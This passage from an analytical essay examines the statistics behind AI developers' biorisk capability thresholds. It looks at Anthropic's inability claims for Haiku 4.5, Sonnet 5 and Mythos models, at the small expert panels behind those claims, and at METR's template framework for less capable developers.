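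It does give a cut-off for autonomous work, which is solving 50 percent of a set of hard software problems. Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6 percent of 45 problems on average. If those problems are a random sample of the work in question, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit is about 49 percent, so the model would narrowly qualify as below the cut-off. Accounting for repeated runs of each problem would lower the limit somewhat.

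Anthropic took some precautions that a statistical limit doesn't include. It tested several versions of the model, including some without safety training, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests. It also ran tests meant for a more dangerous level of capability, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them. These precautions make it less likely that the tests missed abilities the model had, but they don't show how much uplift varies between models with similar scores.

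The comparison also depends on the strength of the evidence on Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial, the upper limit on that model's uplift may have been above the 2.8 times that the company considered acceptable. Even if Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 exactly, Anthropic might therefore not have shown that either model was below that level.

Haiku 4.5 would not clearly have passed the EU's test with Sonnet 4 as the reference either, because some of its scores were higher than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic would have had to argue that those differences were minor and didn't materially raise the risk. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about which tests matter, made by the company after it had seen the scores.

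Nobody can calculate the statistical cut-off that Haiku 4.5 should have met. Anthropic had acquisition-trial results for only three models by then, so a 95 percent prediction limit would probably have been too wide to show that any model fell below the harm threshold, unless the three results lay almost exactly on a line. The decision may have been right, but its error rate is unknown.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

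Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or turn out "overly conservative". Instead, it required a case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

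Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version defined capability levels and the protections each would require (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) explained that those levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

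The ambiguity was one of several reasons Anthropic rewrote its policy. It also cited slow government action and protections at higher levels that no company could achieve alone. The new policy still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed a threshold. But in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on whether a test could "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and more on its overall assessment of risk.

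The cost-ratio rule supports part of this change. Anthropic had found that it could run ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. If safeguards in the invented example fell from $2 million to $200,000, the ratio would become 1 to 1,000, and the six anchors would clear no model. It would then be sensible to put safeguards on every model that might be dangerous and stop arguing about which side of the threshold it was on. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. It found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1, but applied the stronger protections.

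Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on one virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of notable capability. The narrow gap hardly mattered with the safeguards in place, but it would have been too small to rely on if clearing the model had depended on that score. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on safeguards, since users can remove them, so they still need a well-supported inability claim.

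### Few experts at the higher threshold

Anthropic also continues to make inability claims about a higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. For Sonnet 5, the company relied on automated tests and a comparison with the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It ran no expert sessions or trials with human participants, because other Claude models were already more capable. Sonnet 5 exceeded some of the company's benchmarks for notable capability on tasks relevant to CB-2. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, so these benchmarks serve as warning signs rather than cut-offs.

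The judgement is harder for the strongest models. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably fell short of CB-2, but worried about how much that conclusion depended on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability, because it gave the model only one million tokens (pieces of text) for a task on which people could spend two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources. Anthropic also had not disclosed any independent assessment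 of the chemical and biological risks.

A panel of this size can establish little by itself. Even if all three chemical experts had judged the model incapable, the formula for trials in which every attempt fails would give a 95 percent upper limit of 63 percent on the share of similar experts who would disagree. With nine unanimous experts, the limit is 28 percent. These limits assume that the experts judged independently, and they measure only disagreement between experts, who could all be wrong. An expert's detailed reasons can be much stronger evidence than a vote, so the panel's conclusion isn't necessarily wrong, but a panel this small can't provide a numerical error rate comparable to a prediction limit's.

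*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding warning levels between the thresholds so that outsiders can follow decisions in the grey area. A fitted relation could supply these levels. In the invented example, a model that scores 40 passes the 95 percent prediction limit but fails the 99 percent one, and has about a 3 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Publishing that probability would be more informative than announcing that the model is below the threshold. Each level could also require somewhat stronger safeguards than the one before.

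### A template for less capable developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It allows them to rely on inexpensive tests until their models become more capable. A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It scores below the best models of early 2024 on tests of general ability.
2. It scores "substantially lower" than those models and human experts on tests of dangerous capabilities.
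3. It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

The model has to score below a cut-off on every benchmark, so a single high score requires a fuller evaluation. This is stricter than Anthropic's overall judgement of Haiku 4.5. METR leaves the cut-offs blank but lists reference scores beside them. On a test of laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 percent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 percent and its older GPT-4o 57.4 percent. Haiku 4.5 scored 69 percent on a test from the same benchmark, so it probably would not have counted as substantially lower, although the testing conditions may have differed.

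The condition on training data addresses the risk that a model trained specially on biological data is more dangerous than its general benchmark scores suggest. An old fitted relation wouldn't apply to such a model, and no interval around a benchmark score would reveal the problem. METR's list of conditions therefore helps check that a new model resembles the anchored ones.

The template proposes that developers with more advanced models publish two sets of scores. Early warning thresholds are scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. Hazardous capability indicators are the developer's best estimates of what a model with that capability would score. On any one benchmark, the early warning threshold corresponds to the cut-off score, and the hazardous capability indicator corresponds to the score at which the fitted relation reaches the harm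 threshold. Publishing both scores would let outsiders see the developer's safety margin, even if the developer had set that margin by judgement.

To tell whether the margin was wide enough, those outsiders would still need benchmark scores and uplift results for the same models, the precision of each trial, and a harm threshold in the same units as the uplift. The EU chapter, the Haiku 4.5 system card and METR's template don't contain enough of this to estimate the slope of uplift against benchmark score or the scatter around it. A gap of 20 points on a protocol test could therefore correspond to an error rate of 1 percent or 30 percent.
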